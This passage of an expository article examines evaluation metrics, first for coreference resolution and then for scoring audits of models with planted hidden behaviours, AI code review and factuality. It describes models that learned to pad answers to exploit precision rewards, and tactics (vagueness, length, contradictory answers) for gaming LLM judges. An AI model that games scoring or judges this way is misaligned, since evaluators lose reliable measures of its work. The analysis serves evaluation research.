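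Pradhan and colleagues recommend the original formula, which gives 0.444 for the first output. They report that the score falls to 0.333 when the program adds the singleton, but the formula they print gives (4/3 + 1) / 4 = 0.583, because a reference mention on its own always has a precision of 1. The original metric therefore also rewards the second mistake. When they rescored the entries to the 2011 and 2012 CoNLL competitions, B-cubed scores dropped considerably, but the overall rankings barely changed.

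### CEAF

Luo's solution was to count each entity only once. His metric, CEAF (Constrained Entity-Alignment F-measure), aligns output entities with reference entities one-to-one by optimal assignment, and entities outside the alignment receive no credit.

CEAF recall = Σ φ(*K*, *R*) over the aligned pairs / Σ φ(*K*, *K*) over all reference entities

The two versions of CEAF differ in the similarity φ. Mention-based CEAF uses the number of shared mentions, |*K* ∩ *R*|, so its recall is the share of reference mentions that are in the right entity. Entity-based CEAF uses 2|*K* ∩ *R*| / (|*K*| + |*R*|), which is 1 for identical entities and 0 for entities that share no mentions. Its recall is roughly the share of reference entities the program recovered.

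In output (c), the single entity can align with only one reference entity, and they share at most five mentions. Mention-based CEAF is therefore 5/12, or 0.417. For entity-based CEAF, the similarity of the aligned pair is 10/17, or 0.588. Dividing this by the number of reference entities, three, gives a recall of 0.196, and dividing it by the number of output entities, one, gives a precision of 0.588.

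Luo also tested a real program on the documents from the 1995 conference, adjusting a setting to make it produce fewer and fewer entities. The MUC score was highest, at 0.902, when the program returned only 113 entities. Mention-based CEAF peaked at 0.768 with 483 entities, close to the true number, and fell to 0.445 with 113.

*Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* (2024) uses coreference metrics to score programs that link related contributions in a group discussion. One simple baseline labelled about 40% of all pairs as linked. That baseline and the language model LLaMA 2 both had recall at or near 100% under MUC and B-cubed, but extremely low recall under entity-based CEAF.

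One-to-one alignment has a cost, however. Moosavi and Strube illustrate it with a news passage that refers to the American administration eight times, four times by name or as "it" and four times as "they", "them" or "their". One program finds all eight mentions but returns them as two entities of four. Another finds only the first four and misses the rest. The table gives their F1 scores as percentages:

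| Output | MUC | B-cubed | Mention-based CEAF | Entity-based CEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves, as separate entities | 92.30 | 66.66 | 50.00 | 44.44 |
| One half only | 60.00 | 40.00 | 66.66 | 66.66 |

The first program made every correct decision that the second one made, and more. But CEAF can align only one of its two halves with the reference entity. The other half gets no credit and its four mentions count as wrong, which reduces precision from 4/4 to 4/8. Recall is 4/8 for both programs, so the first program would score higher under CEAF if it deleted one of its correct halves.

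The entity-based version also weights every entity equally. In this passage, missing the administration altogether lowers a program's score no more than missing an entity with two mentions.

### BLANC

BLANC, from 2011, returns to links, but it counts every pair of mentions instead of the minimum needed to connect them. It also counts pairs that belong apart. Singletons then affect the score, because keeping a mention separate from all the others is a series of correct decisions. If *C* is the set of pairs that a grouping puts together and *N* the set that it keeps apart, recall for each kind is

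recall for links = |*C*(reference) ∩ *C*(output)| / |*C*(reference)|

recall for non-links = |*N*(reference) ∩ *N*(output)| / |*N*(reference)|

Each kind has its own precision and F1, and in Pradhan and colleagues' version, BLANC is the mean of the two F1 scores.

Luo's twelve mentions form 66 pairs, of which 21 belong together and 45 belong apart. If an empty category scores 0, BLANC is 0.84 for output (a), 0.62 for (b), 0.24 for (c) and 0.41 for (d). BLANC therefore ranks (d), which links nothing, above (c), which links everything, and this reverses Luo's order. People could reasonably disagree about which of the two is worse. A bigger problem is that nearly all pairs belong apart in a text with many entities. A program that was given the mentions and linked none of them would then have an F1 near 1 for the non-links and a BLANC score of about 0.5.

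### Credit for mentions without correct links

Suppose the reference entities are {a, b} and {c, d}, and a program returns {a, c} and {b, d}. Both of its links are wrong. MUC is 0, but B-cubed and both versions of CEAF are 0.50, and BLANC is 0.25.

B-cubed and CEAF give credit because they count shared mentions. The sets {a, b} and {a, c} share a, but finding a mention doesn't show that the program identified what it refers to. BLANC gives credit because the program correctly kept a apart from d, and b apart from c. Moosavi and Strube call this the mention identification effect. Under these metrics, a program can raise its score by including more of the right mentions, even if it groups all of them wrongly.

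They measured the effect on a real program's output for the CoNLL 2012 test set, which has 19,764 mentions in 4,532 entities. First they removed 1,075 mentions that appeared in the reference but had no correct link in the output. This should have raised precision and left recall unchanged, since no correct link was lost. Then they went back to the original output and made it worse by linking reference mentions that the program had missed to others that they didn't belong with. They did this in two ways, once with 1,350 wrong entities of two mentions each and once with 283 larger ones. The table gives the F1 scores:

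| Output | MUC | B-cubed | Entity-based CEAF | BLANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.60 | 60.52 | 57.05 | 61.31 |
| 1,075 wrongly resolved mentions removed | 75.24 | 60.67 | 53.27 | 59.25 |
| 1,350 wrong pairs added | 69.38 | 62.21 | 58.35 | 67.68 |
| 283 larger wrong entities added | 71.90 | 64.60 | 56.51 | 67.87 |

Only MUC worked as it should, with its recall staying at 69.31 throughout. Removing the errors lowered entity-based CEAF by almost four points, with both precision and recall falling. Adding 1,350 wrong entities raised BLANC by more than six points. Adding the wrong pairs also improved CEAF, but adding the larger wrong entities lowered its F1 slightly, from 57.05 to 56.51, although Moosavi and Strube say that the wrong additions improved it.

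MUC is immune because it counts only links, but it is also the metric that gives 0.90 to a single all-inclusive entity.

### The average of three metrics

The organisers of the 2011 and 2012 CoNLL competitions ranked programs by the mean of their MUC, B-cubed and entity-based CEAF F1 scores. Researchers still use this mean, usually calling it the CoNLL score or CoNLL F1.

Averaging the metrics has some merit. MUC favours merged entities and CEAF penalises them, so an output that exploits one metric will often lose on another. The averages for Luo's outputs (a), (b) and (c) are 0.85, 0.78 and 0.58, which is the right order. When Moosavi and Strube put all the mentions found by a program into one entity, the average was 17.33, compared with about 63 for the best programs.

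Moosavi and Strube object that averaging three unreliable scores doesn't produce a reliable one. Errors cancel only if they go in different directions, and two of the three metrics share the mention identification effect. Their experiment supports this objection more strongly than they say, because they don't report the averages for the altered outputs. The original output averages 63.39. Removing the 1,075 wrongly resolved mentions lowers this to 63.06, and adding the 283 larger wrong entities raises it to 64.34. The cleaned output has the lowest average of the four, and one of the two corrupted outputs has the highest.

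They also object that an average F1 hides whether a program is precise or thorough, which matters because some uses, such as summarising texts, need high precision. Duron-Tejedor and colleagues think that averaging is probably worse than reporting the scores separately, because they have so little in common. Full-length novels show how far apart they can be. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025) tested a program on French fiction, supplying it with the correct mentions. The table gives its F1 scores:

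| Texts | MUC | B-cubed | Entity-based CEAF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts of 2,000 tokens | 92.43 | 70.67 | 75.59 | 79.56 |
| Three novels, 93,019 tokens on average | 96.64 | 52.36 | 46.45 | 65.15 |

On the novels, the program's output looks almost perfect when scored with MUC, but it seems to recover fewer than half of the characters when scored with entity-based CEAF. A reader who saw only the average of 65.15 would miss this disagreement and wouldn't know that MUC rose as the texts got longer.

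In his doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) calls the average pervasive but disputed and says it has no empirical motivation. He adds that the three metrics are often highly correlated on popular test sets, whereas Moosavi and Strube describe the agreement among them as low. The results of the 2012 competition are compatible with both descriptions. The four best programs by average were also the top four under each metric, in almost the same order, but a program called xu came 5th under MUC and 11th under entity-based CEAF. The metrics give similar rankings when programs differ greatly in quality, but conflicting ones for some of the smaller differences, where researchers most need a metric to decide.

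### LEA

Moosavi and Strube proposed LEA (Link-based Entity-Aware metric) to avoid all of these faults. Like BLANC, it counts every link within an entity, but it ignores pairs that belong apart. An entity with *n* mentions has links(*n*) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. For each reference entity, LEA computes the share of these links that appear in the output, then weights the entity by its number of mentions:

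LEA recall = Σ |*K*| × (Σ links(|*K* ∩ *R*|) / links(|*K*|)) / Σ |*K*|

The inner sum covers all output entities, so several can contribute to the score for the same reference entity. Size is the default weight, but an evaluator can choose another measure of importance.

Moosavi and Strube work through an example from Pradhan and colleagues in which the reference entities are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f, g}, and the output entities are {a, b}, {c, d} and {f, g, h, i}. The output contains one of the first reference entity's three links (a–b) and one of the second's six (f–g), so recall is (3 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/6) / 7 = 0.24. The shares of each output entity's links that appear in the reference are 1, 0 and 1/6, so precision is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 4 × 1/6) / 8 = 0.33. F1 is 0.28, lower than the scores from all the other metrics, which range from 0.36 for BLANC to 0.53 for mention-based CEAF.

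Two entities that share only one mention have no link in common, so the swapped pairs {a, c} and {b, d} score 0. The formula also ranks the two outputs about the American administration correctly. Splitting the eight mentions into two halves keeps 12 of the 28 links, for an F1 of 0.60, while returning only one half keeps 6, for an F1 of 0.35. Luo's four outputs score 0.84, 0.70, 0.48 and 0.

In the 2012 competition, switching from the average to LEA moved xu from 9th place to 5th, ahead of the programs chen and chunyuang. Those two had included 1,850 and 1,735 reference mentions that had no correct link, compared with 757 for xu. Moosavi and Strube suggest that the mention identification effect had inflated the averages of chen and chunyuang.

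One reported weakness of LEA is that it penalizes a wrong mention equally in small and large entities. If a program adds one wrong mention to a correctly resolved entity with *n* mentions, the output entity has *n* + 1 mentions, and (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of its links are correct. It therefore contributes (*n* + 1) × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) = *n* − 1 to the numerator of precision, which is 2 less than its size. The loss is 2 whether the original entity had two mentions or ten.

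Coreference metrics disagree about how serious some errors are. Moosavi and Strube compared splitting an entity of 20 mentions into 18 and 2, splitting it into 16 and 4, and splitting an entity of 10 into 5, 3 and 2. B-cubed, CEAF and LEA penalize the 18–2 split least. CEAF and LEA penalize the three-way split most, B-cubed ranks it in the middle, and BLANC penalizes it least. MUC gives both two-way splits the same score because each loses one link. Moosavi and Strube concede that people would also find these errors hard to rank.

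### Criticism of LEA

LEA treats a singleton as having one link, to itself. This lets it score singletons, but it also means that LEA again gives a program credit for finding mentions without linking them to anything. Moosavi and Strube's tests couldn't reveal this because the CoNLL 2012 data has no singletons. *Realistic Evaluation Principles for Cross-document Coreference Resolution* (Cattan, Eirew and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the problem with news reports about two nominations for US surgeon general. The reference has five singletons and two larger entities, one for each nomination.

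Counting singletons, which are mentions that corefer with no other mention, can make LEA score the worse linker higher. In one example, the first program finds every mention but merges the two nominations and adds the singleton "announcement" to them. The second program keeps the nominations apart but attaches "announcement" to one of them, misses two singletons and gets the boundaries of two others wrong, for example returning "News that" instead of "News". The second program is clearly better at linking, but its LEA score is 50.0 and the first program's is 69.0. B-cubed and entity-based CEAF also score the first program higher. Without the singletons, the LEA scores are 42.1 for the first program and 80.0 for the second.

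Cattan and colleagues found that singletons inflate scores on real data too. On ECB+, a collection of news stories with many singletons, a baseline that received the correct mentions and linked none of them had a LEA score of 35.0 and a CoNLL average of 38.8. Excluding singletons reduced both scores to 0 and lowered the CoNLL average of their own program from 81.0 to 71.1. They recommend using one score for how well a program finds mentions and another, which excludes singletons, for how well it links them.

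Lion-Bouton, Grobol and colleagues (2020), in *Comment arpenter sans mètre*, tested whether the metrics behave like measures of distance. They defined the distance between two groupings of mentions as 1 minus their score, and checked the triangle inequality, which requires that this distance never be greater than the distance by way of a third grouping. They tested every combination of three groupings of up to five mentions and found violations for every metric except mention-based CEAF. One of their counterexamples for LEA uses the groupings a = {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}; b = {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}; and c = {1, 2}, {3}, {4}, {5}, where the numbers stand for mentions.

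Under LEA, the distance from a to b is 0.40 and the distance from b to c is 0.31, but the distance from a to c is 0.73, more than their sum of 0.71. This violates the triangle inequality. Lion-Bouton and colleagues argue that such violations make scores hard to interpret, because two very similar outputs can get very different scores.

The violation here is small, and a metric can pass the test and still measure quality poorly. Mention-based CEAF passed, yet it is one of the two metrics that score finding half of an entity higher than finding both halves separately. The test doesn't cover that comparison because it compares only groupings of the same mentions. If the second program had returned the four missing mentions as singletons, the two outputs would have tied at 50, which is still a serious fault because the metric would give no credit for linking those four mentions correctly.

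There is little evidence about which metric best reflects human judgement. In *A Methodology for the Comparison of Human Judgments With Metrics*, Borovikova, Grobol et al. (2022) inserted errors into the coreference annotations of short French texts and asked 12 people to rate the results. On the main scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, the metrics' scores were on average 0.23 to 0.32 higher than the ratings, with LEA the closest and B-cubed the furthest.

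This is weak support for LEA. The raters agreed so little that Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.11 over all the examples and about 0.27 on the easier ones. If every metric gives higher scores than the raters do, the metric with the lowest scores will come closest to them even if it is no better at separating good outputs from bad. A correlation between scores and ratings would have been more informative.

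Duron-Tejedor and colleagues doubt that any single score can be adequate. Nearly half of the mentions in *Manon Lescaut* refer to one character, the Chevalier des Grieux, so nearly half of LEA recall for the novel would depend on him. If a program split his mentions into two equal groups, LEA recall would fall by almost a quarter, while MUC would lose one link out of more than 11,000. Duron-Tejedor and colleagues report that a program that analyses French fiction does make such splits. They propose separate scores for main characters, minor characters and singletons, but haven't tested this.

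### Recent practice

LEA hasn't replaced the average. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) uses the average as its overall benchmark and reports LEA alongside it. *Any Other Thoughts, Hedgehog?* leaves LEA out, partly because weighting entities by size makes no sense for its task.

*Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli, 2026) also separates finding mentions from linking them. It reports one F1 for mentions and another for links, the second computed with the correct mentions supplied. It breaks both down by entity type, such as person, place or event, using labels from another program. In a manual check on part of one dataset, those labels had an F1 of 88%.

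Scoring mentions and links separately shows where a program fails, while a combined score shows only that one version is worse than another. Gatti and colleagues compared existing versions of the same program, including one trained on OntoNotes, which is mostly news, and one trained on LitBank, which is English literature. They tested both on LitBank and averaged the scores over the kinds of entity. The version trained on news had a mention F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.78 for the version trained on literature, but both had a link F1 of 0.53. Training on news had made the program worse at finding the mentions that LitBank's annotators mark, but not at linking them.

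The standard metrics assume that each mention refers to one entity, so they don't fit texts in which a mention refers to several. For example, a story may introduce Anna and Tom separately and then call them "they". According to *Scoring Coreference Chains with Split-Antecedent Anaphors* (2023), many datasets now mark such cases, but the standard scoring program can't evaluate them. The paper proposes extending the existing metrics to cover them.

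Porada's thesis examines the reference groupings rather than the formulas. He uses criteria from the social sciences to assess whether coreference tests measure what researchers think they measure. The criteria include whether people agree on the definition of what is being measured and whether different tests of it give consistent results. He compared programs on seven datasets and found that their rankings can change substantially from one dataset to another. The results often reflected differences in how the datasets define coreference. For example, Duron-Tejedor and colleagues note that PreCo links two generic nouns, such as two general references to whales, while OntoNotes and LitBank don't. A program that links them counts as correct on PreCo but not on the other two, whichever metric the evaluator chooses.

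## Precision when reference lists are incomplete and answers are padded

Precision counts an answer claim as an error whenever the reference list has no match for it. This is fair only if the list includes everything true that the auditor could have reported. Otherwise, the auditor can lose points for a real discovery. Precision also counts every matched claim as a success, even if it is repeated, trivial or vague, so an auditor can gain points by padding an answer with such claims.

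### Real behaviours missing from the list

So far, claim p4 in the audit example, that the model slips errors into the code it writes, has been a false accusation. Suppose the researchers now test the model's code and find that the auditor was right, because their extra training had a side effect that nobody had looked for. All four of the auditor's claims are then true, but the scores stay the same until someone adds the behaviour to the list as r5:

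| Pairing rule | Reference list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | r1–r4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unrestricted | r1–r5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| One-to-one | r1–r4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-to-one | r1–r5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

If *u* of an answer's *n* claims are true but unmatched only because the reference list omits them, precision is too low by *u*/*n*. This penalizes auditors who report true findings the list omits. An auditor who makes four true claims, two of them unlisted, gets a precision of 0.50, while one who makes three listed claims and one false accusation gets 0.75, even though only the second made a mistake.

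Researchers who plant behaviours in a model know what they planted, but not what else is wrong with it. Evaluations of AI code review have the same problem. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that a language model had written, and scored reviewers' findings against those errors only. The model that wrote the material presumably made other mistakes, and reporting one of those counts as a false positive.

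*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), another study of code review, omits precision for this reason and reports only how many known defects the reviewers found. This avoids penalizing valid comments, but it doesn't measure how many comments are wrong or irrelevant.

### A separate label for unlisted claims

Evaluators can also give true but unlisted claims their own label. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, collected 350 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and used the comments that human reviewers had written on them as the reference. A judge model, GPT-5.2, gives each of an AI reviewer's comments one of three labels:

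- Confirmed: a human reviewer raised the same issue in the same area of the code, and it calls for the same kind of change.
- Plausible: the comment is correct about the code shown, but no human reviewer raised it.
- Fabricated: the comment is factually wrong or refers to code that the AI reviewer wasn't shown.

Kumar then pairs the comments one-to-one in two stages. The first stage ranks the confirmed pairs by how similar and how actionable they are, and accepts them greedily from the top. The second compares the remaining comments, except the fabricated ones, with the unpaired human comments. It scores each pair by similarity in meaning, adds 0.15 if both comments concern the same file, adjusts the score for line position, and discards pairs below 0.30. If a comment still has no human partner, Kumar labels it plausible.

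The score for a pull request, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × similarity of matched pairs + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabricated share − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess plausible comments

Efficiency is the confirmed share of all comments, and the last penalty applies only when more than 70% of the comments are plausible. Suppose a reviewer makes ten comments and three are confirmed. If the other seven are fabricated, they lower the score by 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 points, which is more than 0.153, the highest average score of any model Kumar tested. If the seven are plausible, this 0.175-point penalty does not apply.

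When given little more than the changed lines, the eight models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Averaged over three versions of the input, the judge labelled between 19% and 42% of their comments fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found almost the same share of issues, 30% and 31%, but the judge labelled 23% of Sonnet's comments fabricated and 35% of Haiku's. Recall alone doesn't show this difference, and ordinary precision counts both fabricated comments and valid comments that the human reviewers hadn't made as errors.

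The labels contain errors. Kumar applied the rubric again to 30 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with 25. In a sample of 127 comments, a second judge model agreed with the first on 79%. The second stage of pairing can also give a comment credit for matching a human comment when the judge didn't confirm the match. If both comments concern the same file, a similarity of only 0.15 can be enough. Kumar chose this cutoff because no genuine match in the validation sample fell below it, but that doesn't show that the pairs above it are genuine.

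The "plausible" label also covers comments of very different value, including reports of serious bugs that the human reviewers overlooked, correct but trivial remarks, and repeats left unmatched because one-to-one pairing allows only one match per reference comment. A correct comment about a file that the AI reviewer wasn't shown could be labeled "fabricated".

The labels would be harder to apply in an audit. A code review judge can look at the code, but a judge that reads only an audit report and a reference list can't determine whether p4 is plausible or fabricated. To do so, it would need the auditor's conversations with the model, or new tests.

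### Later fixes as the reference

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, use the problems that developers fixed after a review as the reference. They collected more than 500,000 GitHub pull requests that AI tools had reviewed, and report on 18 tools. GPT-5 Nano lists each tool's suggestions and the problems developers fixed, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion. A suggestion that caught only part of a problem counts as a full match.

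Zhang and colleagues argue for this approach partly by pointing to gaps in an expert list. They ran 20 tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had identified 136 issues. At least three independent families of tools agreed on each of 41 concerns that weren't on the list. Several tools could make the same mistake, but when Zhang and colleagues checked the most common concerns, many were genuine bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported. The list also contained at least three issues that were wrong or debatable.

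A rough calculation shows how much such gaps could lower measured precision. Against the expert list, commercial tools had a median precision of 44.5% and a median recall of 46.7%. A tool with these scores would have found about 64 of the 136 issues and made about 143 comments. If all 41 extra concerns are genuine and the tool found 15% of them, its precision would rise to about 49%, or to about 58% if it found them at the same rate as the listed issues.

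Gaps in the reference list make precision too low, as Zhang and colleagues say. They also say the gaps make recall too high, but this is true only if the tool finds the missing issues less often than the listed ones. In the audit example, adding r5 raised recall.

Using later fixes as the reference replaces these gaps with others. A suggestion counts as wrong if the developer agrees with it but postpones the work or fixes the problem in a separate pull request. If the tool and the developer both overlook a problem, it never enters the reference. More than half of the pull requests show no human activity after the review, so no one can tell whether the developer rejected the suggestions or never read them. The default filters remove these pull requests and some others, leaving 41% of the total.

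Two checks by human experts give a rough idea of the remaining errors. In the first, experts matched 125 suggestions to fixes without seeing the judge's decisions. They were uncertain about 14 and agreed with the judge on 85.6% of the rest. This check didn't test whether the judge had listed all the suggestions and fixes. In the second, experts assessed 150 comments directly and decided that 60.7% identified a real issue. For 10 of the 11 tools, this share was higher than the tool's precision based on later fixes. Each tool had only 6 to 32 comments, but a gap in this direction is consistent with developers not acting on some valid suggestions.

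The choice of reference affects rankings too. For the 11 tools scored against both the expert list and developers' fixes, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 by precision but at −0.05 by F1, so a tool's F1 rank on one reference gave almost no information about its F1 rank on the other.

Audits rarely produce a record of later fixes. To get the same information, someone would have to investigate each unmatched claim, as the researchers in the example did with p4.

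### A length allowance instead of a count

Researchers who evaluated question-answering systems in the early 2000s avoided counting an answer's claims. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes a trial with 25 questions such as "What is mold?". Human assessors could list the facts a good answer should contain and find them in the systems' answers, but they found it unworkably hard to list every fact an answer contained. To illustrate the difficulty, Voorhees asks how many facts are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'".

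Without that count, there is no denominator for precision. Recall alone wouldn't work either, because a system could return the entire document collection and get a perfect score. Voorhees therefore gives each answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every listed fact that it contains:

length-based precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance, otherwise allowance / length

Each fact adds to the allowance only once, so repeating it eventually lowers the score. Recall counts only the facts that the assessors mark as vital, but every listed fact adds to the allowance, so an answer can include the less important ones without gaining or losing much.

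Because length is a crude substitute for precision, Voorhees's F score treats recall as five times as important as precision. Two sets of assessors produced the same ranking of eight systems, except that two with nearly equal scores swapped places. Giving precision more weight changed the ranking more, moving a terse system from fourth place to first and a wordy one from sixth to last. TREC, an annual competition for search and question-answering systems, adopted the method. By 2004 it treated recall as three times as important as precision, according to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

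The allowance wouldn't penalise the auditor for reporting an unlisted behaviour. The four claims in the example contain 177 characters, and the three reference claims they cover earn an allowance of 300, so precision is 1 whether p4 is true or false. The auditor could add three more accusations of the same length, all invented, and keep a precision of 1. A smaller allowance would penalise true and false claims equally. Because the method doesn't distinguish between them, it is unsuitable as the only check on an audit, where a false accusation is more serious than excess length.

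### Padding with true claims

If an answer has *a* matched claims out of *n*, adding *k* more matched claims changes its precision from *a*/*n* to (*a* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*). This raises precision whenever it was below 1, even if the new claims only repeat old ones.

Suppose the auditor adds six paraphrases of p1, "the model goes along with false statements about medicine", and p4 is still false. Under unrestricted pairing, precision rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and F1 from 0.75 to 0.82, although the report contains no new information.

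A trivial claim such as "the model answers questions" is true but lowers precision against a short reference list, because it matches nothing on the list. Against a large source such as Wikipedia, almost any obvious truth counts as supported. A short list is therefore vulnerable mainly to repetition and to vague claims that a lenient judge accepts, such as "the model is sometimes unreliable about health". The judge's instructions can help with vague claims. Sheshadri and colleagues tell their judge that vague or general observations aren't enough and that a prediction must strongly imply the planted behaviour.

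In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how far padding can raise FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. They wrote a few uninformative and repetitive biographies, had a language model produce more in the same style, and trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. Mistral's precision was 54.0% for normal biographies, 83.0% for uninformative ones and 78.0% for repetitive ones. GPT-2's uninformative biographies reached 82.2%, also well above Mistral's normal ones.

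Padding can hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and then added uninformative or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

### How Core selects claims

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, goes between the splitter and the judge. It passes on only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other:

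1. An existing splitter divides the answer into claims.
2. A small model trained to recognise implication checks whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. At least a set share of the selected claims must pass this test, since splitters sometimes invent claims.
3. The same model compares every pair of claims. If either implies the other, Core can select only one of them.
4. A second model estimates how probable each claim is, given a few statements that are true of almost any subject. For biographies, these include "this is a person" and "this person exists". If the probability is *P*, the claim's weight is −log *P*, so surprising claims weigh more. Core drops claims that the obvious statements already imply.
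5. An optimisation program selects the permitted set of claims with the highest total weight, and the judge checks only those.

With equal weights, the fifth step would select many small claims over one large one. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer that says a coin landed both heads and tails. Selecting the two parts separately would give a precision of 50%, because one of them has to be right. With the actual weights, the step instead selects the combined claim because it is less probable, and the precision is 0.

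In the audit example, p2 and p3 both imply p1, because agreeing with a wrong dosage and agreeing with doctors' false statements are both ways of going along with false medical statements. Core would therefore drop p1 and any paraphrases of it. Two of the remaining three claims match, so precision is 0.67, but the match between p2 and r1 is debatable. If the judge rejects it, precision falls to 0.33, because Core has removed p1, which clearly matched r1.

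The table shows some of the results, with precision in per cent. "Uninformative" and "repetitive" refer to the models trained to pad their answers.

| Topic | Scoring | Mistral, normal | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| | With Core | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 0.7 |
| Geography | Original | 79.9 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 75.8 |
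| | With Core | 78.3 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 1.7 |
| Medicine | Original | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 49.5 |
| | With Core | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

With Core, the normal answers scored well above the padded ones on every topic, and the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals. But Core also lowered the scores of normal medical answers by 12 points, compared with 4 for biographies and less than 2 for geography. It may have removed legitimate repetition from the medical answers, or useful claims that were easy to guess. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the adjusted scores with human ratings, so their results show that Core resists this kind of padding, but not that it measures the quality of ordinary answers better.

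*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) removes trivial claims with a simpler method. It checks each sentence against the question, without the sources, and discards any sentence that the question alone supports. In an audit, this would remove claims that follow from the auditor's instructions, such as "the model has a hidden behaviour".

### Padding that nobody asked for

Models can learn to pad when training rewards a precision score. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced five training methods meant to make models more accurate. One includes a reward of *S*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *S* is the number that the evidence supports. Four supported claims out of five earn 0.67, but sixteen out of twenty earn 0.76, even though precision is 0.80 in both cases. After training with this method, 36% of the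 model's biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward that combines precision, level of detail and relevance. When detail had a large weight, the trained model made 88% more factual claims than the original model and its precision was 22 points higher, but its answers won only 45.7% of comparisons with the original model's answers. When the reward left out detail, precision rose by 23 points and the win rate was 54.4%. Answers can therefore be more precise and more detailed but less useful.

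### Tactics that mostly failed against judges

Some padding is meant to sway the judge's verdict rather than change the number of claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added content-free phrases to summaries and scored them with six automatic methods. Scores from most of the specialised models rose, often by more than the gap between a less accurate summariser and a more accurate one. Scores from a general language model that was simply asked to rate the summary hardly changed.

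Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested judges that compare a free-text answer with a reference answer. Two models answered 3,565 questions from two exam-style benchmarks, first in three or four sentences and then with three tactics:

- writing 10 to 15 sentences instead
- being vague and including several possible answers when unsure
- stating the right answer early and a contradictory one later

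For example, one question asked how the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion compare with those from hydrogen. The normal answer was that they are one ninth as long. The vague answer was that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number".

Khatore and colleagues report that all three tactics lowered the average score with every judge except Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the four, which was too generous on one benchmark. In their detailed results, however, vague answers raised the average in 5 of 16 comparisons when the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, including two with another judge, Qwen3 4B. When the judges gave scores between 0 and 1, vague answers raised the average in 7 of 16 comparisons, all involving answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the weaker of the two models. All the increases were small.

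Vagueness turned a wrong answer into an accepted one in at most 9.4% of cases under yes-or-no judging. Under graded judging, it raised the score in 13% to 49% of cases. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an increase of only 0.1 counts as a success on the graded scale. Neither accounts for answers whose scores fell.

The failure of these tactics is only partly evidence of good judging. The prompt for vague answers allowed the model to be inaccurate, so some of those answers may have deserved their lower scores. Khatore and colleagues also used fixed prompts, and note that an attacker who searched for the most persuasive wording might do better.

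Their judges gave one verdict on the whole answer, so they could reject an answer that contradicted itself. A judge that reads one claim at a time can't do this. If an answer names both Madrid and Barcelona as the capital of Spain, the judge will accept Madrid and reject Barcelona, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.50. The answer gets partial credit for a guess even though the judge assessed each claim correctly.

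### One-to-one pairing, removing duplicates and recall alone

One-to-one pairing prevents a report from raising its score by repeating a claim. The report with six paraphrases of p1 has ten claims, but only two can be matched, so F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.29. Voorhees applied the same principle to list questions in TREC 2004. If a system returned several versions of the same correct answer, only one counted as correct, but all of them were included in the denominator of precision.

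In an audit report, however, another claim about the same behaviour may be useful evidence. Six claims that each name a different drug for which the model accepted a wrong dosage would get the same score as the six paraphrases. The rule also gives the auditor a reason to leave details out, since deleting p2, the claim about dosages, raises the one-to-one F1 from 0.50 to 0.57.

Removing duplicates before scoring would avoid penalising the auditor for them, but precision would then depend on which claims count as duplicates. If two claims are duplicates only when each implies the other, all four claims in the original report stay and precision under unrestricted pairing is 0.75. If one-way implication is enough, as in Core, p1 is removed and precision is 0.67. If claims about the same behaviour count as duplicates, p1 to p3 become one claim and precision is 0.50.

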